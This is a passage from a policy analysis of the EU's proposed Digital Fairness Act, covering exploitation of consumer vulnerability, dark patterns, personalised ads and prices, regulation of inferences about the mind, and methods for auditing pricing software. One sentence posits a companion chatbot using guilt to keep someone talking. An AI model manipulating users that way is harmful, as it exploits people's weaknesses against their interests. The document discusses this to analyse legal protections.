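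The definition still has a high threshold. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation, and that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how someone responds to a seller. Serious debt or an addiction would probably qualify under Article 5(3). An ordinary bad night's sleep probably would not, although a seller can profit from it. An impulsive adult is a doubtful case, because impulsivity is more a common trait than a misfortune.

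Technology companies object that the definition is already too wide. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), a press release from the trade association CCIA Europe, gives addictions and financial distress as examples of what companies would have to foresee. Like CIPL, it warns that companies might have to monitor users and process sensitive information to do so. According to CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), people at a meeting the association held in September had raised the same concern. They thought a definition that depends on a person's circumstances at a particular moment would conflict with data minimisation, the principle that a company should process no more personal data than it needs.

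But a company can often foresee an effect on a group without identifying the people in it. For example, a lender that advertises cash within minutes can expect people in debt to respond. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. A company cannot easily tell how grave a circumstance must be, and the CJEU could take years to clarify this.

CIPL would prefer to define unfair conduct rather than vulnerability. Its suggestions include bans on "exploitative engagement loops" and on personalisation that intentionally bypasses what users want. These terms are no clearer than "vulnerable". The word "intentionally" would also exempt a system that learned to exploit people without anyone intending it.

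The Commission kept the substance of the 2005 Directive's general clause. It did not make exploiting digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence, although the academics and the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project, had both suggested this.

### Interfaces that manipulate

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms and excludes practices covered by the 2005 Directive or the GDPR. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

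It comes with a blacklist of ten designs that would always be illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. She accepts that existing law often prohibits such designs, but points out that they have spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness case by case. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement from the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, cites a 2022 study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the designs do.

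CCIA Europe says the ban on repeated prompts could also cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. If so, Parliament and the Council could add an exception for security and privacy notices.

The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this power and would extend it to the rest of the list, including offline practices. But under the EU's treaties, legislators can delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law, and whether a new outright ban is non-essential is likely to be disputed, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

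An investigator can see all three of Domínguez de Olazábal's examples on a screen. But a genuine offer that reaches someone at their weakest moment looks like any other, so an authority would have to use the general ban in Article 10 and prove that the design was likely to manipulate people. Article 3(3) would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a decision the law protects, a principle that so far appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidance. A companion chatbot that uses guilt to keep someone talking could therefore break the law even if the person buys nothing.

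### Adverts, prices and the missing ban

Article 12 would prohibit adverts based on profiling if they use special-category data or are aimed at people the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. The Digital Services Act already bans such adverts on online platforms, and Article 12 would extend the ban to other traders. Under the CJEU's broad reading of special-category data, no trader could then aim adverts at people it had inferred to be depressed.

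Most other profiling for adverts would remain legal under Article 12. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, an analysis on the German news site netzpolitik.org, writes that advertisers could still target groups such as poor people, people who think of themselves as losers and people who "shop like crazy". Inferring that someone shops like crazy is close to inferring a vulnerability that advertisers can profit from.

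The preferred option in the impact assessment included a more general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The idea had support beyond campaign groups. Busch and colleagues, whose project had industry backing, had recommended a similar ban.

It is unclear why the Commission left it out. One possible reason is the industry's warning that companies would have to identify vulnerable people to comply. But Article 13, which protects vulnerable adults from certain personalised prices, addresses that problem with a provision that traders need not process more data to identify them. The Commission could have included the same provision in Article 12.

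The Commission may also have thought that Articles 5 and 10 would cover the worst adverts. They might, but an authority would have to prove that each practice was unfair. A specific ban would have spared it much of that work, because Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new digital fairness rules automatically unfair. A third possibility is that the Commission was concerned about businesses that depend on advertising. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the impact assessment rejected a stricter rule on addictive design partly because it might disrupt business models. That was a different measure, so its rejection does not prove that the same concern explains the lack of an advertising ban.

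Article 13 would prohibit setting a price by profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. As Meineck notes, companies could still charge other adults more because they seem rich. They could also charge everyone the same price and exploit people through the timing of an offer.

The invented shopping app does that, so Article 13 would not apply to it. Article 12 would probably not apply either, because the users are adults and impulsivity is unlikely to count as special-category data. An authority would have to argue under Article 10 that using someone's impulsivity to choose the hour and the countdown is a manipulative way to run an interface.

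### What a seller has to know

"Reasonable certainty" is a workable test for age, because users may have entered a date of birth or the trader may run a service for schoolchildren. Busch and colleagues recommended the same wording for adverts aimed at minors. The test is much less suitable for vulnerability, because few customers declare that they are vulnerable and a model can only estimate the probability that they are.

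A hypothetical furniture shop has 100,000 customers, 3,000 of whom are in serious financial distress. Its model flags customers who seem short of money, and the shop charges them a higher fee for paying in instalments. The model correctly flags 70% of those in distress, or 2,100 people, and wrongly flags 4% of the others, or 3,880. About 35% of the flagged customers are therefore in distress. The shop can be almost sure that it is overcharging around 2,000 people in distress, but it is not reasonably certain that any particular flagged customer is one of them.

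If the model correctly flags 2,100 customers, it can wrongly flag only about 230 others for each flag to be 90% certain. Most commercial models are far less accurate than that. If courts apply the test customer by customer, a company with a crude model will have a better defence than one with a precise model, even though the crude model may harm just as many vulnerable people and overcharge thousands of others. An authority could avoid this problem by relying on Article 5(3) and what the shop could foresee about the whole group, but the practice would then no longer count as automatically unfair.

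A seller that stores no label has an even simpler defence. Suppose the shop replaces its model with software that tries different fees and keeps whichever earns most from each type of customer. The software may charge distressed customers more without anyone at the shop knowing they are distressed, in which case Article 13 would probably not apply.

The seller might still break other parts of the law. The ban on adverts that use special-category data does not depend on what the trader knows about the person. A trader whose advertising software learned from purchases of medicines could breach Article 12 even if the software never labelled anyone as ill. Article 29 would also prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter. It might apply to a company that deleted the name of a "financial distress" column so that it could plead ignorance, but it is less likely to apply to a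 company that never created the column.

Articles 12 and 13 state that traders do not have to process additional personal data to work out whether someone is a minor or, for prices, vulnerable. This largely answers CCIA's and CIPL's objection, at least for these two articles. It also fits the approach of Europe's data protection regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms not to estimate users' ages and store the results permanently just to comply with the Digital Services Act's rules on minors.

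The clause is sensible for age, because otherwise a small shop might have to check every visitor's identity. The case is weaker for vulnerability, because Article 13 applies only to traders that already profile people to set prices. Requiring these traders to check whether their prices are highest for people in distress would reduce those customers' privacy relatively little, and not knowing mainly benefits the trader.

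The clause's effect depends on what "additional" means. If it refers only to data that the company does not yet have, an authority could argue that the company should have looked for the pattern in its existing records. If it also covers new analysis of those records, a company could keep years of evidence of harm without examining it. The second reading would also discourage companies from testing their prices, because a company that found a problem would then know about it, while competitors that had not tested would not. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by specifying that traders cannot rely on the clause to ignore data they already use for profiling.

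### Off switches, loot boxes and AI agents

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users switch them off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this in the impact assessment because of concerns about consumers' experience and companies' business models.

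Domínguez de Olazábal finds that hard to accept. Among people in the public consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features off by default. That is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people chose whether to respond and the figure leaves out those who opposed any action. The companies' own records are better evidence. They show that few teenagers used optional safeguards, and an off switch would do little for compulsive users if almost nobody used it.

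Busch and colleagues argue that intrusive rules could spoil features that most people use responsibly and push vulnerable users to bypass the controls or move to less safe services. This is a reasonable argument against banning streaks or autoplay altogether, but it is less convincing against turning them off by default, since anyone who likes them could turn them back on in a few seconds.

Meineck and Domínguez de Olazábal both fear a repeat of cookie banners, with so many confusing choices that people blame the law for the annoyance. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks how Article 17 relates to Article 10. She thinks the text needs to make clear that a company cannot defend a manipulative feature by saying users can turn it off.

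Article 15 covers loot boxes, virtual packages whose contents players discover only after paying. Companies could not sell loot boxes to minors. They would have to tell adults what a box might contain and how likely each item is, and let adults switch the boxes off. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for a complete ban on paid loot boxes, which it described as a gateway to gambling. Meineck thinks it strange that the proposal protects vulnerable adults from harmful prices but not from loot boxes. It is hard to see a good reason for the difference, since people with gambling problems are among those most likely to lose money on loot boxes.

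An off switch could be more useful to these players than to most people. Someone who discounts the future steeply may decide in the morning not to buy loot boxes that night, then change their mind when the time comes. The switch would help them stick to the plan if turning the boxes back on took a day, but not if it took a second.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents, which are programs that act on a consumer's behalf, for instance by buying a product or cancelling a subscription. Lawyers quickly drew attention to these rules, for example in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when agents are involved.

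An AI agent that shops for an impulsive person could shield them from pressure, because software need not respond to a countdown timer as a person might. But the agent would work best with information about the person's weakness, and its provider might earn commission on its purchases. The new definition of vulnerability is awkward to apply here because it depends on a circumstance that impairs the consumer's judgement, and an agent might make the purchase without the consumer's involvement, for example while they are asleep.

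### Enforcement by the Commission

National authorities currently enforce EU consumer law. The proposal and a separate regulation published with it would allow the Commission itself to investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and impose fines. The existing cooperation rules define these as practices likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, together representing at least two thirds of the EU's population. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this enforcement power is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, since the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly.

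The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, each country's maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned. For a company with sales of €10 billion worldwide and €500 million in those states, the Commission's limit would be €600 million, while a country could set its maximum as low as €20 million.

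Central enforcement would suit cases about personalised systems, because investigators need access to a company's models and the skills to analyse them. Proving harm to particular customers would still be difficult.

CCIA Europe complains of an "enforcement maze" because data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities could all examine the same chatbot or addictive feature. The complaint has some merit. Domínguez de Olazábal, who disagrees with the association on most other points, also wants Parliament and the Council to clarify how Article 10 fits with the Digital Services Act and existing consumer law.

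### Reactions so far

Industry groups had opposed much of the plan before seeing the proposal. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another technology trade association, argued that existing law already covered dark patterns, addictive features and subscription traps, and rejected a general duty of "fairness by design" as too vague. CCIA Europe now says the EU should enforce the laws it has before adding more. BEUC replies that the Digital Services Act and AI Act cover only specific problems, and that the 2005 Directive, the fallback for everything else, needed reworking. The exclusion in Article 25 supports BEUC's argument. For the most widespread dark patterns, the industry's argument is stronger, because existing law often prohibits them and the main problem has been enforcement.

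BEUC strongly supported the proposal the day before its publication, so its statement does not address the missing advertising ban. Digital-rights campaigners were less satisfied. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026), a position paper from February, had called for fairness by design and by default, and had blamed manipulation on tracking and profiling. The proposal does not restrict most of that profiling. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a comment on netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) calls the proposal a patchwork and a missed opportunity that would leave people exposed to online tracking and the data trade.

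Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog published its analysis on 12 November. Both had broadly supported new legislation. Parliament passed resolutions in 2023 and 2025 calling for action on addictive design, targeted advertising, loot boxes and dark patterns. In February 2026 the Council recognised "the need to address existing regulatory gaps" in consumer law. None of these statements commits either institution to restoring the advertising ban or changing the rule on reasonable certainty.

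Companies would have 12 months to comply once the law entered into force. If negotiations took as long as those on the Digital Services Act, about 22 months, the EU would adopt the law around September 2028 and it would apply from late 2029.

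## Restrict the inference, restrict its use, or audit it

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some of the ways sellers use inferred weaknesses but leave most of the inference itself legal. Legislators who want to go further can ban some inferences, allow them only for protecting people, ban only harmful uses, or require companies to test their systems and accept outside checks. A law can combine these options, and existing law contains a little of each.

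### Banning some inferences

The main argument for restricting the inference itself is that violations are easier to prove. A regulator that waits for harm has to work out afterwards why a particular person received a particular message, using records that the company controls. If the law forbids scoring people's vulnerabilities, the regulator only has to find the score. A stored score can also be misused later if the company is sold or hacked, and customers cannot change how impulsive they are as they would change a password.

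Campaign groups come closest to calling for restrictions on the inference itself. EDRi argues that existing laws deal with visible unfairness, such as misleading terms and flawed consent screens, but hardly address the profiling behind it. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, BEUC asks legislators to consider banning all advertising based on tracking or profiling, and mentions commercial profiles with keywords such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". The right to reasonable inferences is a milder proposal that would make companies justify risky inferences in advance.

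A total ban on inferring vulnerability would stop a betting company from noticing a customer in trouble, so any workable ban needs exceptions. It is also hard to say which predictions count as inferring vulnerability. Predicting when a shopper will run out of dog food is harmless, but the same calculation applied to whisky may reveal a dependence. Legislators could base the rule on what the company takes the prediction to mean.

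Software that never stores a label is harder to regulate. If the law banned impulsivity scores, some companies would switch to systems that learn to pressure impulsive people without scoring them, and regulators would lose the best evidence they have now.

### Allowing them only for protection

Some laws already restrict sensitive information to one purpose. Under South Carolina's rules on online services for children, a company that collects data to check a user's age may not use it for anything else and must delete it afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). A similar rule for psychological weaknesses would let a chatbot company detect suicidal users, or a betting company detect addicts, but forbid both to pass the results to their marketing staff. Companies could then meet any duty to look for signs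 of distress or addiction without using what they find to increase sales.

But "protection" can be interpreted broadly. A lender could claim that it identifies people in financial distress to help them, and then offer them a loan. Legislators could prevent this by listing the permitted actions, such as showing a helpline number, setting a spending limit or stopping marketing. A list would not stop the marketing department from training its own model on the same purchases or bets, so this option also needs a rule on use.

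### Banning harmful uses

CIPL favours bans on particular uses, as do Busch and colleagues, who would ban exploitative personalised advertising and add a standard "privacy button" for switching off other personalised adverts and offers.

A ban on harmful uses still permits harmless predictions. It can also apply to a system that stores no label, because a rule against pressuring compulsive buyers does not depend on how the software found them. Horiuchi considers such a ban the most serious alternative to regulating inference, and accepts that rules on use should take priority wherever legislators can define the harmful act and make someone responsible for it.

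The prohibited act is difficult to define. California tried to stop online services from using children's data or dark patterns in ways that harm children. In 2026 a federal appeals court kept those provisions on hold because it thought phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "well-being" did not tell companies clearly enough what was illegal (Holland & Knight, 2026). Europe's rules use phrases that are about as vague. Legislators can avoid this problem by listing specific tactics, as Washington did for chatbots, but a list won't cover tactics that systems learn later.

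Horiuchi mainly objects that rules on use come too late. A score may pass through several companies before anyone acts on it. By then nobody may know how the first company made it, and the person concerned has had no chance to dispute it. This is a strong argument about data brokers, but it matters less for a shop that makes and uses its own score.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

American legislators also have to consider the First Amendment. Pharmacies know which drugs each doctor prescribes, and for years they sold this information to data companies, which turned it into reports for drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales representatives used the reports to choose which doctors to visit and how to approach each one. In 2007 Vermont banned the use of such records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses, including health research. In *Sorrell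 v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

Vermont's legislators had objected to the records partly because they made sales visits more persuasive. The Court replied that fear of persuasion is not a lawful reason to silence a speaker. It also said that creating and sharing information is speech. A company could therefore argue that computing a score is protected even if it never uses the score, although the Court did not need to go that far to decide the case.

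The doctors, however, were experts who could refuse to see a salesperson, and Vermont did not claim that the marketing was misleading. A system that targets people who find offers hard to refuse has almost the opposite audience.

The Court also suggested that Vermont might have done better with "a more coherent policy" that allowed disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances. A law that permits inferences only for protection resembles that policy, so it may be safer in court than a less strict law that bars only marketers from using them, which looks more like Vermont's.

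Lower courts have since disagreed about how closely to examine privacy laws. The Congressional Research Service finds that some courts review limits on collecting data less strictly than limits on using it. A federal court in Texas, for instance, found that a ban on collecting certain data about minors did not burden speech. Illinois's biometric data law survived a tougher test, which required the state to show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

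Making an inference falls somewhere between collecting data and using it, and none of these cases concerned a psychological score. The Illinois ruling gives the state some support, because software also derives face scans from other data, usually photographs.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy must meet the strictest standard of review. Companies have already cited the ruling to argue against laws on pricing algorithms and AI, according to Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*. A federal appeals court is also considering New York's requirement for a notice about personalised prices, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, has filed a brief defending the requirement.

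### From brain data to any data about the mind

Legislators can also restrict inferences by protecting the data behind them, and some have started with brain data. Companies now sell headbands that measure the brain's electrical activity. Colorado's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "neural data" to the state's list of sensitive data, defining it as information from measurements of the nervous system that a device can process. According to JD Supra, businesses in Colorado generally need opt-in consent to collect or process sensitive data.

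The Colorado law treats neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it covers only if a company uses the data, or intends to use them, for identification. Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* notes that the definition of neural data has no such condition. Even so, a company that used readings from a headband to time adverts, and did not need them to identify anyone, could argue that the law did not apply.

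California's version, SB 1223, took effect on 1 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill expanding definition of sensitive personal information to include neural data*). Its definition of neural data excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information" (Mahoney, 2024, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*). Despite this exclusion, the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

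A law limited to neural data is clear, and it covers devices that may be invasive or hard to remove. But it doesn't cover weaknesses that companies infer from purchases or messages, which are much cheaper to collect than brain signals.

UNESCO went further in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. The Recommendation also covers other data that allow inferences about mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate changes and skin conductance. UNESCO asks governments to treat such data as sensitive and, as Horiuchi points out, to deal with targeted advertising that lacks free and informed consent. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that, under the Recommendation, governments should prohibit the use of neural data in manipulative recommender systems, restrict its use for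 nudging, and ban neurotechnology for marketing during sleep.

It is unclear how far the non-binding Recommendation applies to ordinary commerce. UNESCO's examples are bodily signals, and the rules on recommender systems and nudging that Inside Privacy describes concern neural data. A government could reasonably extend the principle to purchase records, but it would have to decide for itself which companies have which duties.

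### Horiuchi's scheme

In August 2026, Horiuchi, of Rikkyo University in Tokyo, tried to turn UNESCO's principle into rules. They cover a system if it meets three conditions. Software must produce or shape a representation of a person, such as a score, an alert or a string of numbers that no human can read. Someone must present or use the representation as evidence of how the person thinks, feels, decides or controls themselves. And the representation must be linkable to an identifiable person.

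The scheme covers an inference about a person's susceptibility regardless of its accuracy or the source of the data, even if the company calls it "engagement" or "propensity". It does not cover ordinary recommendations based on past purchases, and a purchase history does not count as such an inference merely because it correlates with a trait.

Duties then build up in three stages. A company that collects data to make such an inference must give notice, get permission and collect no more than it needs. Once it has made the inference, it must let the person see and correct it, and limit how long it keeps the result and who receives it. It must also record how it made the inference, so that nobody reuses a score from a clinic to choose employees. A company that acts on the inference must check that it is valid for that use and must not use it to manipulate people. Meeting a later duty doesn't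 excuse breaking an earlier one, so a customer's agreement to receive offers doesn't excuse secret profiling.

Seven questions then decide how strict the duties are. The table applies them to the invented shopping app.

| Question | If yes | The shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the system meet the three conditions? | The scheme applies | Yes, because the score describes self-control and belongs to an account |
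| 2. Does it keep adapting to the person without valid consent, in a way that could override an important choice? | Presumptive ban | Doubtful, because few single purchases are that important |
| 3. Is the inference or its use hidden? | May contribute to a ban | Yes |
| 4. Does it inform a major decision, such as one about a job, credit or health care? | Tier 3, and may contribute to a ban | No |
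| 5. Would refusing cost the person something important that they cannot get elsewhere? | Tier 3, and may contribute to a ban | No, only a discount |
| 6. Does it involve invasive or continuous monitoring, disclosure of a sensitive trait, or vulnerable people? | At least tier 2 | Yes, because the app logs behaviour continuously |
| 7. Could the system foreseeably make a serious error that is hard to reverse? | At least tier 3 | Arguably, if compulsive buyers fall into debt |

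Tier 1 suits something like a mood diary that stays on the user's phone. The company must explain what the software infers and let people delete the results. Tier 2 adds explicit permission that people must renew, evidence that the inference is valid, and a way to correct it or pause the system. Tier 3 also requires independent review, tests across different groups of people, and a procedure for challenges.

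The second question leads directly to a presumptive ban. A practice can also be presumptively banned if it meets three conditions together. The practice must be hidden or practically impossible to refuse. The inference must concern a "core attribute", such as mental health, political commitment or a personality trait that reveals a vulnerability. And the company must use the inference either for a major decision or for "personalised manipulation", which means exploiting a susceptibility to impair someone's considered choice. A company that wanted an exception would have to prove that it had legal authority, that the practice was necessary and that no less restrictive method was available.

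The shopping app keeps a hidden score that reveals weak self-control and uses it to show people a countdown when they are least likely to think. A presumptive ban would therefore cover the app, and a discount campaign would almost certainly not qualify for an exception. No existing law settles the app's status as clearly.

The company could, however, announce what it was doing. The practice would then no longer be hidden, so unless the second question applied, the app would drop to tier 2 or 3. It would need explicit permission, which many people would probably give for a discount.

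A competitor that stores no score is more likely to escape the rules altogether, because nobody at the company treats its software's internal numbers as evidence about anyone's mind. Horiuchi would consider how the software uses those numbers as well as what the company calls them, but a regulator would have to test the system to show that they work as a measure of susceptibility. Horiuchi also concedes that the thresholds between tiers are design choices unsupported by evidence.

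### What an auditor would look at

A test can reveal unequal treatment whether or not anyone intended it, which is the best reason for requiring audits. Horiuchi would require independent review for the riskiest permitted systems. BEUC would not go as far, but it would make businesses prove that they comply with the law once consumers report possible misconduct.

An auditor with access to the system would begin with the data it uses and what it was trained to optimize. A list of inputs isn't enough to show how the system uses them, because the hour of a purchase, for example, may help detect either fraud or fatigue. The auditor can retrain the model without that input and see which customers' offers change. If the change mainly affects people who return most of what they buy at night, the auditor should ask the company whether the model is targeting customers when they are tired.

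Auditors can also look for traits that a model has learned but does not label. Many models convert each customer's history into a list of numbers. An auditor could give volunteers a test of impulsivity, then train a simple program, called a probe, to predict their results from the model's numbers. If the probe also predicts the results of volunteers it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about impulsivity.

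In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used this method on a chatbot's language model. They found representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and changing those representations changed the chatbot's answers.

The second step matters because a model can contain information it does not use. Suppose the auditor nudges the numbers for an average customer towards those of impulsive volunteers, and the chance of a late-night message rises from 5% to 11%. Nudges of the same size in random directions change that chance by less than one percentage point. This would be good evidence that the model acts on something close to impulsivity, though the probe might have picked up a related trait, such as working night shifts.

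Experiment logs show what happened to real customers. The auditor would want to know which versions of an offer the company tried and whether it rejected any that sold well but led to refunds or complaints. A law could also require companies to keep giving a random group of customers a standard treatment.

The comparison group would have to be large. If 2% of a million users are compulsive buyers, a 1% comparison group contains only about 200 of them. For an outcome that normally affects 30% of these buyers, such as an unpaid bill, the audit could reliably detect only a difference of at least about nine percentage points. A 10% group would reduce that to about three points. Companies would object to giving up tailored selling for a tenth of their customers, although they could still sell to those customers without tailoring.

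### A worked audit with test accounts

An outsider can audit the system without seeing the model by using matched test accounts. Suppose an auditor creates 2,000 accounts with the competitor that stores no score, all with the same stated age, type of phone and spending, and randomly assigns each to one of two scripts. The 1,000 "impulsive" accounts browse late at night, buy within seconds and abandon baskets. The other 1,000 browse during the day and take their time. After a month, the auditor counts how many accounts in each group received a high-pressure offer, defined in advance as one with a countdown of 15 minutes or less.

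Of the impulsive accounts, 120 receive one, or 12%. Of the others, 80 do, or 8%. The gap is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between repeated audits, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134

or 1.34 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times that figure, so it runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap of this size in either direction would appear only about three times in a thousand audits.

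Because the auditor assigned the scripts at random, the difference in behaviour very probably caused the difference in offers. The audit does not show which behaviour mattered. The software may have responded only to the late hour, which the auditor could check by running both scripts at noon. The audit also does not show that the company inferred impulsivity. Because it used test accounts instead of real customers, it does not show that impulsive people behave like the script or that anyone bought something they regretted.

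The calculation also assumes that each account is independent. If the auditor ran the accounts in batches of 50 from the same computers, the company's software may have treated all the accounts in a batch alike. Even a correlation of 0.03 between accounts in a batch would widen the interval to about −0.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero. With only 100 independent accounts in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of about −4.3 to 12.3 points. A company could easily commission an audit of that size and announce that it had found no significant difference.

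### Who audits, and how companies could cheat

The EU's largest platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending them. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and charge the company. The regulator would also have to decide which companies need an audit, because companies may not volunteer. New York City has required employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023, but lets them judge whether the requirement covers their use of a tool. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits.

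Auditors need access to the system, but Horiuchi warns that outside review cannot replace evidence a company never kept. Auditors need less cooperation from the company if they use test accounts, though a website's terms may forbid them. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, DC, ruled that researchers who break such terms do not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law, but the website can still close their accounts.

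Audit requirements can also face free-speech objections. California required online services to assess the risks they posed to children, but in 2024 a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and found that requirement unconstitutional on its face (Friel, 2024). The law required companies to give their opinions on how children might come across harmful material. Requiring companies to disclose counts of who received which offer might be easier to defend in court, because those counts are factual and courts have upheld some factual disclosure rules under a more lenient standard.

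Companies can also evade an audit by making their software behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Shopping software could likewise detect test accounts and show them less exploitative offers. An auditor can check for this by comparing the offers shown to test accounts with offers voluntarily shared by real customers with similar histories.

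A company can also pass the audit legally. In the worked example, it could close the gap by sending high-pressure offers to 12% of customers in each group. Impulsive customers would be no better off, and another 40 in every 1,000 ordinary customers would face the countdown. This would look like an improvement in an audit that only compares groups, so the auditor also has to measure how much pressure people receive and what happens to them afterwards.

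### Checking without identifying people

Checking whether a company treats vulnerable people worse requires identifying them, which again raises CCIA and CIPL's objection about extra profiling. CIPL adds that companies might avoid techniques that hide personal details in their data, because doing so would make it easier to show that they had not targeted anyone vulnerable.

An audit largely avoids this problem because it needs only a sample of customers, or no real people if it uses test accounts. To study real customers, a university could recruit volunteers and give each a questionnaire about compulsive buying. It would then ask the company for the offers sent to every volunteer and compare those sent to vulnerable volunteers with those sent to the rest. The university would not share anyone's answers, so the company would not learn who was vulnerable.

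Recruiting enough people would be slow. If 2% of customers are compulsive buyers, the university would have to screen about 50,000 to find 1,000. It could find them faster through debt advisers, but people who have sought help may differ from those who have not. The university would also have a more reliable list of compulsive buyers than the company's model could produce, so the rules on storage and reuse would have to apply to the auditor as well.
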